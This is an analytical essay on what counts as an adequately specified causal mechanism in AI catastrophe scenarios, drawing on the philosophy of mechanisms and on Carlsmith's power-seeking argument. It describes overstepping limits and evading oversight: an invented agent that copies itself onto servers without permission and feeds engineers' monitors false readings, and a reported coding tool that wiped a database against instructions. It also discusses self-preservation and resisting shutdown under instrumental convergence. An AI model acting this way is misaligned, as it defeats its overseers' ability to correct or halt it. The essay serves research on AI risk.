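# What Counts as an Adequately Specified Causal Mechanism in AI Catastrophe Scenarios

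## What a catastrophe scenario claims and why its detail is disputed

An AI catastrophe scenario describes how advanced artificial intelligence could do harm on the scale of a whole society or the human species. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised this worry in the early decades of computing, and recent progress in AI has revived it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research survey by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, finds that experts disagree widely. Some regard human extinction as a plausible result of losing control of AI systems. Others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch the danger in time. Much of this disagreement is about the future of the technology, but some is about how many of the steps between a working AI system and a catastrophe an author has to describe before anyone should believe the scenario.

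### The parts of a scenario

A scenario describes a course of events that ends in a stated harm, such as extinction or the permanent disempowerment of humanity. That harm is the scenario's endpoint. A threat model is the general account of who or what causes the harm, by which steps, and under which conditions. One threat model can underlie many scenarios. Because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in computer security, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls the same exercise "risk modelling". Developers can follow this voluntary code to meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and those who sign it commit to writing their own risk scenarios.

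Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep resources, influence or freedom of action beyond what anyone has authorised. Loss of control, in its broad sense, means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Either can occur without the other, because an attempt to gain power can fail and a malfunction can cause people to lose control of a system that isn't seeking power. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability, so someone with a credence of 2% in a scenario thinks it has a one in fifty chance of happening.

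An invented example shows how a scenario can be divided into steps. A cloud-computing company lets an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, run its data centres. Training rewarded the agent for avoiding interruptions, and it now tries to prevent any interruption of its own processes. So it starts copies of itself on customers' servers without permission. Engineers notice and try to delete the copies, but the agent feeds their monitors false readings and restarts from machines they have not found. Hospitals and water utilities that rent those servers lose them for months, and people die. The steps are that a system acquires unwanted aims, acts on them, overcomes resistance, and causes lasting harm.

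The steps raise questions about how the training produced that aim, why the engineers could not cut the power, and why the hospitals had nothing to fall back on. The third step is the least detailed, because "restarts from machines they have not found" covers a great deal of work that the story never describes. Philosophers of science would call such a description a mechanism sketch if nobody knows how to fill its gaps, and a mechanism schema if known parts could fill them. If the endpoint changed from "people die" to "everyone dies", the first three steps could stay word for word, but the fourth would need a far longer explanation than a failure of rented servers.

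The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead lists three conditions. AI systems would need capabilities sufficient to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment environment that gives them the access and opportunity to do so. The list is useful, but it does not specify the order of events or how one event causes the next.

### The complaint that the accounts are vague

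Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, complain that AI safety researchers mostly describe loss of control in "comparatively vague and *a priori* terms", relying on general reasoning with little observation. Their leading examples are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence, an AI far more able than any human, would pursue its own goals regardless of human welfare unless its makers had explicitly designed it to share human values. Bostrom argued that such a system could outsmart any containment. Dubber and Lazar think arguments of this kind establish only that catastrophe is conceivable.

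They make the same objection to more recent work. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that a superintelligent agent with misaligned objectives, or goals that conflict with what people intended, could clash with human interests. Dubber and Lazar reply that the "operational mechanism" by which the agent would turn misalignment into large-scale damage remains unspecified. They object partly because an account without a mechanism gives no "action-relevant guidance", and a reader with only the general argument may well conclude that the world can wait for clearer signs.

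Dubber and Lazar instead describe a military AI cyber agent, a program that plans and carries out cyber operations for a state without human direction. For each of the seven stages into which the defence company Lockheed Martin divides a cyberattack, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final goal, they cite AI tools that already did some of the work by mid-2025. In their scenario, a government instructs the agent to disrupt another country's election. The agent breaks into the electoral commission's network and learns from stolen documents that staff print the polling rolls a week before the vote, so it wipes the servers and backups eight days before the vote. This detail is valuable because specialists can dispute any step. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that the weak point is the agent's ability to choose independently what to do once inside a network, which was technically possible when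 they wrote but not yet a reality.

The comparison with Bostrom is imperfect, however, because Dubber and Lazar describe a shorter path to a smaller harm. Their detailed story ends with a spoiled election. To get from there to a catastrophe, they need two much more general arguments. The first is that states will point such agents at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening civilians is a means of coercion. The second is that copies spread redundantly across networks would be very hard to root out. They use "catastrophic" in the legal scholar Richard Posner's sense, for enormous losses that start at about the scale of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. They also have much less to explain about where unwanted aims come from, since a government supplies the agent's hostile purpose.

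Their complaint nonetheless has support from people who take loss of control very seriously. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works on the implications of advanced AI. They counted a passage as a scenario only if it gave a detailed narrative of the events, or an abstract but highly detailed argument about how an AI system could cause the outcome. This left 40 loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of them concrete enough for the team to estimate the outcome's economic cost.

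The figure of 12 in 40 is easy to misread because the last filter tested how well an author had described the endpoint, and four of the twelve scenarios end in human extinction, which Stix and colleagues admit is unusually simple to quantify. It is more telling that they sorted the scenarios by outcome because most had several mechanisms, often cascading, that they found largely impossible to delineate consistently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists a lack of detailed threat modelling among the key gaps in the evidence. The shortage of worked-out paths is therefore almost agreed upon, but people dispute whether it matters.

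Many who worry about AI say that nobody needs to know the exact path to catastrophe, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without foreseeing a single move. Stix and colleagues make a similar argument that does not depend on a supremely intelligent opponent. They reason that AI systems will probably keep improving, and that economic and strategic pressure will lead people to give those systems wider access in places where mistakes have serious consequences. Society then enters what they call a state of vulnerability, in which AI systems have, or could get, everything they would need to cause a loss of control. Any trigger would then be enough, including misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. Because nobody can guarantee that malfunctions will never happen, they think it highly unlikely that society would escape such a threat indefinitely.

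This argument does not require a particular path, but it relies heavily on the word "eventually." Almost any accident that remains possible year after year will happen given enough time. The argument gives no rate for the event. It also gives no estimate of severity, which depends on the steps the argument leaves out.

### What the detail is for

Dubber and Lazar want detail mainly as a basis for action, while their opponents are mostly defending a belief. Estimating a probability is a third purpose, and a description that is good enough for one of these purposes can be useless for another.

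To believe that the danger is real, a reader needs a reason to think that at least one path to catastrophe is possible. A general argument can provide one if its premises are true and do not assume the conclusion. Bostrom's argument, at least as Dubber and Lazar summarise it, is vulnerable on the second point, because the premise that a superintelligence could outsmart any containment already includes most of what a sceptic wants explained. Evidence that the Report's conditions can hold in real systems would also help, even if nobody could yet say in what order the events would happen.

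Estimating a scenario's probability requires more detail. A common method is to estimate the chance of each step, assuming the earlier steps have happened, and then multiply these estimates. If nobody has described a step, nobody can defend the probability assigned to it. Dubber and Lazar distrust such "compounding" of conditional probabilities when no evidence-based model supports it. The Report adds that capabilities may interact in ways researchers do not yet understand well, so even good measurements of an AI system's separate abilities would not give the chance that it combines them successfully. Stix and colleagues decline to assign a probability to any scenario.

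A planner can often choose a countermeasure without knowing every detail of a scenario. Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, which gives a system only the permissions its task requires. In the data-centre example, an agent that cannot create new processes on customers' servers cannot copy itself there, whatever its aims and however it acquired them. Stix and colleagues base their recommendations on measures of this kind because knowledge of dangerous capabilities and propensities is so limited. They look at where an organisation deploys a system, which tools and resources the system can reach, and what it has permission to do with them. Dubber and Lazar recommend, among other things, analogue backups for critical infrastructure. To see why these would help, a planner must know where the damage would occur but needs to know almost nothing about the attacker's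 motives.

A countermeasure therefore needs detail only about the step at which it intervenes, and the rest of the story can stay vague. This weakens one part of Dubber and Lazar's case, since a vague account of an AI's aims is compatible with precise advice about its permissions. But it does not remove the need for paths altogether. Stix and colleagues themselves call for threat modelling to find out how a failure in one system could spread to others, and nobody can decide which permissions are dangerous without some idea of what a system might do with them.

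Policymakers cannot put off acting until scenarios are detailed enough for every purpose. The Report calls their position an "evidence dilemma". They may adopt ineffective or even harmful measures if they act on thin evidence, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society exposed.

### Two official meanings of loss of control

How much an author has to explain also depends on what the author claims has happened, and the official documents describe different outcomes. The Code of Practice, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists possible sources of the risk, including misalignment, deception, self-replication and power-seeking behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a much stricter definition, in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining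 control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

Stix and colleagues applied two definitions of loss of control to a real case: the Code's, and that of the Report's 2025 edition, which required "no clear path to regaining control". An AI coding system had wiped a company's production database although its user had explicitly told it to change nothing. The Code's definition arguably covers this event, because the user clearly failed to direct the system reliably. The Report's 2025 definition does not, because people easily regained control. The 2026 wording also excludes the event, but it clarifies a point that Stix and colleagues had found unclear by counting cases where recovery is possible at enormous cost as loss of control.

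Under the Code's definition, an author has described a loss of control once the agent copies itself and ignores its instructions. The data-centre story can therefore stop after the second of its four steps, and evidence for those two steps is not hard to find. Under the Report's definition, the author must also explain the third step, by showing why switching off the machines, isolating the network or seizing the hardware would all fail or cost too much to attempt. The word "anyone" in that definition also excludes cases where a thief steals a model and runs it, because somebody still controls the model even though the developer has lost it.

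Neither definition establishes that loss of control ends in extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a study of emergency response, adopts the Report's wording because it confines the subject to catastrophic and existential cases, but notes in a footnote that even an irreversible loss of control will not always lead to extinction or catastrophe. An author who means extinction therefore has to explain how an uncontrolled system would cause it. Stix and colleagues try to separate these outcomes by severity. "Deviation" is harm below about $1.4 billion, a threshold they adapt from an American national risk assessment. "Bounded" loss of control is very damaging but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction.

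Whether a recent event counts as a loss of control depends on the definition. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, before people halted them. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI responded with a brief whose definition is close to the Code's. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines control as lost when people can no longer depend on being able to steer an autonomous AI system, keep it within limits or halt it. The breach could be called a loss of control under that definition for as long as it lasted, but under the Report's definition it would qualify only if stopping the agents had been extremely costly. The Panel itself claims only that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that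 allowed it had all come together in a real system.

Both official definitions also leave open what "control" is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that work on the subject often never defines the word, and argues that sufficient disruption can make humans lose control without any AI gaining it. The Report also distinguishes "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control erodes, but its section on loss of control concentrates on the active kind. A passive scenario doesn't require a machine to seek power or defeat anyone, but its author has to explain why people keep handing over decisions and why they cannot take them back when they want to.

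## Mechanism sketches and mechanism schemas

To explain why people could not take back control, an author has to say how one state of affairs produces another. Philosophers of biology have studied this kind of explanation since the 1990s, mostly by examining how laboratory scientists develop it. They call their approach the new mechanism, and readers can use it to tell harmless omissions in a causal story from damaging ones.

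### Entities, activities and the links between them

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a set-up condition to a termination condition. Entities are things, such as molecules or cells, and activities are what those things do. On this account, only activities bring about change. Penicillin, for example, cures pneumonia through what it does. The word "causes" therefore explains very little until a more specific verb, such as "burns" or "pushes", replaces it. Organisation covers the arrangement of the entities in space and the order, speed and duration of their activities.

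Their main example is how a nerve cell's voltage changes when a signal arrives. Sodium ions are more concentrated outside the cell than inside, and proteins in the cell's membrane can open to let them through. A spreading electrical charge repels a positively charged, corkscrew-shaped part of such a protein. The corkscrew turns and opens a pore. Another part of the protein then moves into the pore, and its pattern of charges makes the pore selective for sodium. Sodium flows in and the voltage rises.

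The set-up conditions include the concentrations, the position and structure of the proteins, and background factors that textbooks often leave out, such as temperature and acidity. The termination condition is the raised sodium level and voltage inside the cell. Biologists choose this as the end because it completes what they regard as a single process, although the natural processes continue beyond it.

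The stages amount to an explanation only if they have productive continuity, meaning that each stage brings about the next without a gap. In a mechanism drawn as A → B → C, the arrows represent this continuity, and an arrow explains something only if it stands for an activity that somebody can name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives the example of Tuesday, which always precedes Wednesday but does not produce it. A timeline of events, even one with precise dates, may therefore not describe a mechanism.

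Every description of a mechanism also has to stop at some level of detail. Molecular biologists stop at molecules, ions and chemical bonds, and rarely go on to quantum physics, because their field treats chemical bonding as unproblematic. Machamer and colleagues call this "bottoming out". The stopping point differs between fields and can change over time.

### One diagram as a sketch and as a schema

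Cells build proteins by joining amino acids in a particular order, and in the early 1950s nobody knew how they got the order right. As Darden recounts in *Strategies for Discovering Mechanisms* (2002), James Watson proposed an answer in 1952, which can be written as DNA → RNA → protein. In his proposal, RNA carried the pattern out of the cell's nucleus, but Watson could not yet specify how.

In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of protein synthesis. It showed where the energy for joining amino acids comes from and where in the cell they are joined, but it included no step that could put them in order. Machamer and colleagues call it an incomplete sketch, and they consider the missing ordering activity a worse fault than the missing parts.

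Researchers filled the gap between DNA and protein with several kinds of RNA, as biochemists reasoned backwards from the finished protein and molecular biologists reasoned forwards from DNA. Messenger RNA copies the order of the bases, the chemical units that spell out a gene. Each transfer RNA carries one amino acid and attaches to the matching place on the messenger by hydrogen bonds, which are weak attractions between complementary bases. A particle called the ribosome holds everything in position while the amino acids join. By about 1970 researchers had worked out the details, and DNA → RNA → protein was textbook knowledge.

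A student can fill in that line for a particular case. One gene for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, has the bases CTC at a certain point on the strand that the cell copies. The messenger RNA then has GAG, and a transfer RNA with the bases CUC binds to it and delivers the amino acid glutamic acid. If the middle base of the DNA changes from T to A, the messenger RNA has GUG and the cell inserts valine instead. People who inherit this substitution from both parents have sickle-cell disease.

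A mechanism schema, as Machamer and colleagues define it, is a truncated, abstract description that can be filled in with known parts and activities. A mechanism sketch has gaps in its stages, or lacks its lowest-level parts, and nobody yet knows how to fill them in. Watson's line "DNA → RNA → protein" was a sketch in 1952 but a schema in 1970, because biologists could by then supply the missing detail.

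Darden (2008), in *Mechanisms and Models*, uses boxes to describe how a sketch becomes a schema. A component is a black box when researchers know neither what it is nor what it does. It is a grey box when they know or conjecture what it does but not what it is. It is a glass box when good evidence supports it and its parts are visible.

A reader therefore cannot tell a sketch from a schema by its length, because the difference depends on what specialists know. "The agent steals an administrator's password" is short, but it is a schema because security engineers can list the known ways of doing it. A page about how an agent "wins the trust" of a government can still be a sketch if it includes no specific steps that could replace that phrase. A short description can also apply to only a few cases. The line RNA → DNA → RNA → protein is as abstract as Watson's, but it holds only for retroviruses.

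Gaps in a mechanism sketch are easy to miss when a word stands in for a missing step. In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver calls words such as "activate", "encode" or "process" "filler terms" when they indicate that something happens without showing how. He accepts a filler term if scientists can replace it with a well-understood process, or if the author openly treats it as a placeholder. It becomes a problem when people forget that it is provisional and have only an "illusion of understanding". Diagrams make this worse, because an arrow between two boxes looks the same whether or not anyone knows what it stands for.

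In AI scenarios the usual filler terms are "escapes", "outsmarts" and "takes over". One phrase can contain both kinds of omission, as when the invented data-centre agent "restarts from machines they have not found". Restarting a program from another machine is routine, so that part is a schema. Somebody would still have to explain how the agent keeps those machines hidden from the engineers who own them.

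Few descriptions are purely sketches or purely schemas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the distinction may be too sharp, since the difference is a matter of degree. A single scenario often contains some steps that specialists could fill in and others that they could not, so it makes more sense to classify each step than the whole scenario.

### From how-possibly to how-actually

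An account can have no gaps and still be false. In 1954 the physicist George Gamow proposed that amino acids fit into holes along the DNA helix. Watson proposed that the holes were in RNA instead, because biochemists had evidence that proteins form there. He suggested that the surrounding bases gave each hole its shape, amino acids dropped into the holes that fitted them, and neighbouring amino acids then bonded into a chain. Machamer and colleagues call this a plausible schema, because its parts and activities could have produced an ordered protein and it agreed with the evidence that RNA was involved. It failed when researchers found that species with very different DNA had very similar RNA in their ribosomes, so the holes could hardly have differed enough to produce such different proteins.

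Craver places accounts on a scale by how well they match the real mechanism. A how-possibly account describes parts and activities that would produce the result if they existed, though its author may not know whether they do. A how-plausibly account is more or less consistent with what is known about the parts, their activities and their organisation. A how-actually account describes what in fact produces the result. This scale is independent of completeness. For example, Watson's line of 1952 was right despite its many gaps, and the story of the holes was wrong even though it was complete.

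Accurate prediction is not enough to move an account up the scale. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that reproduce the electrical pulse in a squid's nerve fibre. They tentatively imagined particles moving inside the membrane, but warned that the equations' success was no evidence for that mechanism, because equations of a very different form would probably have worked equally well.

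Knowing only a reliable pattern becomes a practical problem when conditions change. Craver cites Daniel Povinelli's experiments in which chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a small trap in its floor. Only three of the seven learned to avoid the trap, by always inserting the stick at the end farther from the peanut. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless, they kept following the rule. Planners want a mechanism partly because knowing it lets them tell when such a rule will stop holding.

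The history of ion channels, the proteins that let sodium into the nerve cell, shows how evidence about a mechanism's parts can strengthen an account of it. Bertil Hille, one of the researchers who proposed the channels, recalled that at the annual meetings of the Biophysical Society between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists would ask anyone who used the word "channel" to declare first that it had no mechanistic implications. The doubts faded as biochemists isolated the proteins and worked out their sequences, and as other researchers blocked them with drugs and recorded the behaviour of single channels.

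Craver draws several criteria from this history for deciding whether a proposed part is real. Independent methods should detect the part, and changing it should change something else in the mechanism. The part should also exist under the conditions the explanation is about, not only in a contrived experiment. This last criterion matters for anyone who cites laboratory tests of AI systems in support of a catastrophe scenario.

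### How much detail is enough

None of this settles how far an author must go in filling in a schema. Craver distinguishes an ideally complete description, which includes everything relevant to the phenomenon, from a pragmatically complete one, which satisfies whoever asked for the explanation. He thinks the ideal version would be too unwieldy for people to use. In later work with David Kaplan, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, he measures completeness against the mechanism itself. A complete description would contain all the relevant parts, activities and organisation, and nothing irrelevant. They call this "Salmon completeness", after the philosopher Wesley Salmon. They do not think a description that falls short of it is necessarily deficient, and insist only that some details are necessary.

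Critics have accused mechanists of believing that more detail is always better. Craver denies holding that view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*. *Mechanistic Abstraction* (2016) similarly argues that even an ideally complete explanation typically involves abstraction and so does not require maximal detail.

Levy and Bechtel (2013), in *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms*, argue that some explanations succeed because they leave out particulars. The pattern of causal connections sometimes accounts for a mechanism's behaviour, and graph theory can describe that pattern without saying what the parts are. Biologists call small recurring patterns network motifs. In one common motif, A acts on C directly and also switches on B, and C responds only when A and B act on it together. Whatever A, B and C are, a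 brief signal from A ends before B has built up, so C stays off.

Stix and colleagues' argument has a similar form. They claim that any trigger would be enough in a sufficiently vulnerable society. If they are right, they don't need to name the trigger, but they still have to show that the connections exist and that a failure would spread along them.

Michael Strevens, in *Depth* (2008), offers a procedure for deciding what to leave out of an explanation. It starts with a causal account detailed enough to entail the event, then removes each item or makes it less specific. If the account still entails the event, the omitted detail made no difference and should be left out. In Dubber and Lazar's election story, it matters that the agent wipes the servers before staff print the polling rolls, but it probably doesn't matter whether it does so eight or nine days before the vote. By this standard,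 details that make no difference make a scenario a worse explanation, even if they make it more vivid. The procedure only works on an account that already entails the outcome, and a scenario whose central step is an unexplained "takes over" entails very little.

Philosophers may agree less about the value of abstraction than they appear to. Clarke argues in *The Explanatory Virtue of Abstracting Away from Idiosyncratic and Messy Detail* that those who praise it value four different kinds of abstractness, each for different reasons.

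Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, doubts that the mechanists have a workable standard. Franklin-Hall compares four accounts of how a nerve cell releases a chemical signal at one end after receiving one at the other. The textbook account describes receptors, channels and ions. The second describes a slight vibration of the membrane that always accompanies the incoming signal but has no effect on what follows. The third divides the cell into four large chunks, each of which changes the state of the next. The fourth follows every atom. All four describe organised parts that change in regular ways between input and output, but only the textbook account seems to explain anything.

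Mechanists reply that a good account cites causes, divides the system into its proper parts and stays at the right level of detail. Franklin-Hall calls these principles "promissory notes". Under Craver's test, for instance, a part is a genuine component if intervening on it can change the behaviour of the whole and intervening on the whole can change the behaviour of the part. But quarter-cells pass this test. Mechanists could say instead that the proper parts are the ones scientists accept, though Franklin-Hall objects that this only reports what scientists do.

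Franklin-Hall's quarter-cell example raises a problem for summaries of AI scenarios. The four steps of the data-centre story, from unwanted aims to lasting harm, are in the right order and each leads to the next, but they are hardly more informative than four chunks of neuron. Her criticism is a weaker objection to the distinction between sketches and schemas, because asking whether anyone can fill in a step does not require a theory of proper parts. But it makes any fixed number of steps, or any single level of detail, hard to defend as the point at which every scenario becomes adequate.

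Some political scientists who use process tracing, a method of testing causal chains against evidence from individual cases, set a stricter standard. Derek Beach and Rasmus Brun Pedersen, in *Process-Tracing Methods*, ask researchers to unpack a mechanism into parts and to say, for each part, which actor does what and how that leads to the next part. They contrast this with minimalist accounts that leave the causal links unexplained. David Waldner, in *What Makes Process Tracing Good?* (2015), adds that the steps must be jointly sufficient for the outcome. A scenario whose steps merely "could lead to" one another would fail Waldner's test. Almost any activity divides into smaller ones, so a field also needs some agreement about where to stop unpacking.

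### What does not carry over to a catastrophe

Machamer and colleagues developed their account for molecular biology and neurobiology and left open whether it applies to social mechanisms. The mechanisms they describe are regular, meaning they work the same way under the same conditions, always or for the most part, but human extinction could happen only once.

Regularity is the smaller problem. Later definitions of mechanism omit it to allow for mechanisms that work only once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a historian who speaks of the mechanism that gave rise to the First World War. Darden also allows that a schema may represent a unique historical event. Regularity can even be a conditional claim that if all the conditions were the same, the same result would probably follow, and an author can make such a claim about something that has never happened.

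A more serious problem is that no AI catastrophe has been observed. Craver's first requirement is an accurate description of the phenomenon, including the conditions that prevent or modify it. Biologists could produce nerve pulses in the laboratory, apply a toxin that blocks the sodium channels, and watch the pulses fail. Nobody can do anything comparable with a global catastrophe. Historians of the First World War know that the war happened and can work backwards from it, whereas a scenario's author has to show that the outcome would follow. A scenario as a whole therefore cannot be a how-actually account in advance, although some of its early steps might be.

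A record of past cases can take the place of a mechanism. For example, one can explain a case of lung cancer by citing smoking, without describing how smoke damages the lung, because doctors had good reason to accept the connection after comparing smokers with non-smokers. AI catastrophes have no such record, so the case for a catastrophe scenario depends more on the described mechanism, unless a general argument is strong enough without one.

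A scenario may also depend on AI systems that nobody has built yet. Progress can turn a sketch into a schema even if the wording stays the same, as it did with Watson's line, so a judgment about a scenario can become outdated. People who study AI risk also haven't settled which activities are basic enough to need no further explanation. Specialists may well accept "steals a password" as basic, but they don't agree to the same extent about "manipulates an electorate".

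The biggest difference may be that engineers, police forces and armies would try to stop a catastrophe and would change their methods as they learned, whereas nothing in a nerve cell tries to keep sodium out once the channels open. The closest biological equivalent is an inhibiting condition, such as the toxin that blocks the channels, and Craver expects anyone who understands the nerve pulse to be able to explain why the pulse fails under that condition. Someone writing a scenario has the opposite task of explaining why the things that would normally prevent the harm did not.

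Biological mechanisms often work by removing an obstacle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes cases in which a mechanism acts by inhibiting an inhibitor. The failure of a safeguard can likewise help cause a disaster, and it belongs in the scenario as a separate step.

### Five questions for any scenario

Adding barriers to the mechanists' account gives five questions to ask about a scenario. An answer is adequate if the scenario includes the detail or if specialists could supply it on request. A scenario with adequate answers to all five is complete, but it may still be false. Watson's story of the holes in RNA, for example, had a clear endpoint, definite parts and a named activity at every step, and only evidence could show that it was wrong.

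1. Is the endpoint specified? The author should say what the harm is, how large it is and whether people could recover from it. "Loss of control" and "catastrophe" are too elastic to serve as endpoints without further explanation.

2. Are the actors specified? They include the AI systems and also the people, companies and governments whose conduct the story depends on. The reader needs to know what each can do, and what it has access to, when the story begins.

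3. Are the activities specified? Each actor needs a verb that a specialist could break down into known operations. "Copies its files to a rented server" passes this test, and "takes over" does not.

4. Are the links between steps specified? The author should show why each step brings about the next under the stated conditions, since coming later is not enough. If the argument rests on a pattern of connections and leaves the trigger open, the author has to defend the pattern.

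5. Is the failure of barriers specified? For each safeguard that would ordinarily stop the story, including people who notice and respond, the author should say what defeats it or why it comes too late. In the data-centre story, that means explaining why nobody could cut the power.

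## The argument that AI systems will seek power

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that by 2070 people could lose control of AI systems that then permanently disempower almost everyone. This leading version of the power-seeking argument is a list of numbered premises without a scenario, so a reader has to work out what each premise predicts before asking the five questions. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability, but the causal steps are the same whatever the probabilities are.

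### The six premises

The argument begins with AI systems with three properties. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that this model fairly accurately represents the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. Carlsmith's first premise is that building such systems will become possible and affordable.

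A system qualifies if it behaves enough like a planner that people can predict it by treating it as one, even if it has no explicit list of goals. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, plans but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the game board. In 2021 Carlsmith could not tell whether a text generator such as GPT-3 planned. Companies now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and OpenAI's agents used one of the listed skills, hacking, against Hugging Face in 2026. The vaguest phrase in the premise is "some set of tasks", because it leaves open which skills would make a system dangerous.

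The next premise is that companies and governments will have strong incentives to build and use these systems. Carlsmith's main reason is that the systems are useful, since tasks like selling products or winning elections take planning and an understanding of how the world works. Planning can even come from parts that don't plan. In one of his examples, a company automates its chief executive with four programs: one proposes plans, another predicts their earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and the last divides them into tasks. He also counts planning that nobody asked for, just as there are incentives to make flammable tables if the cheapest way to make tables is from flammable wood. The premise has no troublesome filler term, because buying useful software is a familiar activity for firms. Carlsmith warns, however, that people have a poor record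 of predicting which human abilities a machine will need for a task.

The next premise is that it will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they meet in use, than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy. He calls behaviour misaligned when it is unintended because of a problem with the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price is incompetent, not misaligned. An electricity controller that starts sending power only to town A, when its designers wanted it to serve town B as well, is misaligned but isn't seeking power. It would be seeking power if it hacked into extra computers to plan its deliveries, or resisted attempts to take it off the grid.

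"Problems with their objectives" is the filler term in this premise. The premise includes the actors, which are the developers and their systems, but not what the developers do that gives a system the wrong objective.

Carlsmith then supposes that some deployed systems receive inputs on which they seek power, causing more than a trillion dollars of damage in total. "Seek power" is not a filler term here, because he lists concrete forms of it. A system might copy itself, obtain money, impersonate people, mislead its overseers or take control of factories. Security specialists could break most of these down further. The trillion dollars is harder to account for, because attempts to take control of factories don't cause damage on that scale unless they succeed.

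The remaining causal premise is that some of this power-seeking will "scale" until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. The premise uses that one word to cover everything that people, companies and armies would do in response. Carlsmith expects the response to be difficult because a power-seeking agent, unlike nuclear contamination, would work against the people trying to contain it. This explains why familiar safeguards might perform worse than usual, but it doesn't identify a safeguard that would fail, so the premise itself doesn't answer the fifth question on the checklist.

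Carlsmith's last premise is that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This premise is a value judgment and adds no further event to explain. It also defines the outcome more clearly than many scenarios do, since the harm is permanent and nearly universal but need not involve anyone's death.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) maps Carlsmith's premises onto its own list and adds a separate claim that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. This claim matters for any scenario in which a system behaves well only while developers are testing it.

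### Why different goals could lead to the same behaviour

Carlsmith relies on instrumental convergence to explain why a system with the wrong objective would try to gain power. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Nick Bostrom, following the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, argued that a few instrumental goals would serve almost any final goal: staying in existence, keeping one's present objectives, thinking better, and having better technology and more resources. A system whose only goal is to prove theorems and one whose only goal is to sell shoes could both benefit from more computing power, and neither can work toward its goal once somebody turns it off.

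Carlsmith gives a small example from an OpenAI experiment in which researchers trained software agents to play hide-and-seek. They rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight, but the hiders learned to seize ramps and lock them away from the seekers.

Carlsmith claims that if a system uses strategically aware planning to pursue problematic objectives, then "in general and by default" it will seek power on some inputs. He allows for exceptions, such as an electricity controller that plans carefully for town A but never considers a plan that involves gaining power, perhaps because it was penalized in training for every visible attempt. But Carlsmith thinks this would be "a delicate dance" to achieve, because the controller would have to keep overlooking something useful that it knew enough about the world to recognize.

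The argument depends on the prediction that a system will seek power if it can see that power would help, and Carlsmith acknowledges that this is a weak point. He says he has tried to build the validity of such predictions into his definitions of planning and strategic awareness, so the prediction is close to true by definition for a system that fits those definitions well. The uncertainty is then whether real systems fit them, and Carlsmith warns that an author can easily use a weak sense of "planning" in one place and a strong sense in another.

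### What the theorems prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize instrumental convergence in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). The philosopher David Thorstad restates their main results in a simplified form in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). In the model he describes, an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A policy determines its move in every state. A discount rate, γ, makes later rewards count for less, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible discounted total. The theorems are about agents that follow optimal policies, and the model includes no training.

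Power, in this model, is an agent's average ability to get what it might turn out to want:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total reward that the best policy earns starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which Turner and colleagues subtract because power should concern the future. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction in front keeps the result finite when the agent weights the distant future heavily.

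Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A state whose only future is permanent shutdown then has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state from which the agent can choose between two rooms and stay there forever has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3. With nine rooms, the power is 9/10.

Turner and colleagues prove that, for most reward functions, a state with more options has at least as much power as a state with fewer. In their sense, one state has more options than another if the futures available from it contain a copy of those available from the other, after some relabelling of states. They also prove that an optimal agent will tend to choose an act that leads to more options, provided that no other act leads to the same places. This condition excludes many everyday choices, because an agent that can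 go back and choose again can reach the same places by several routes.

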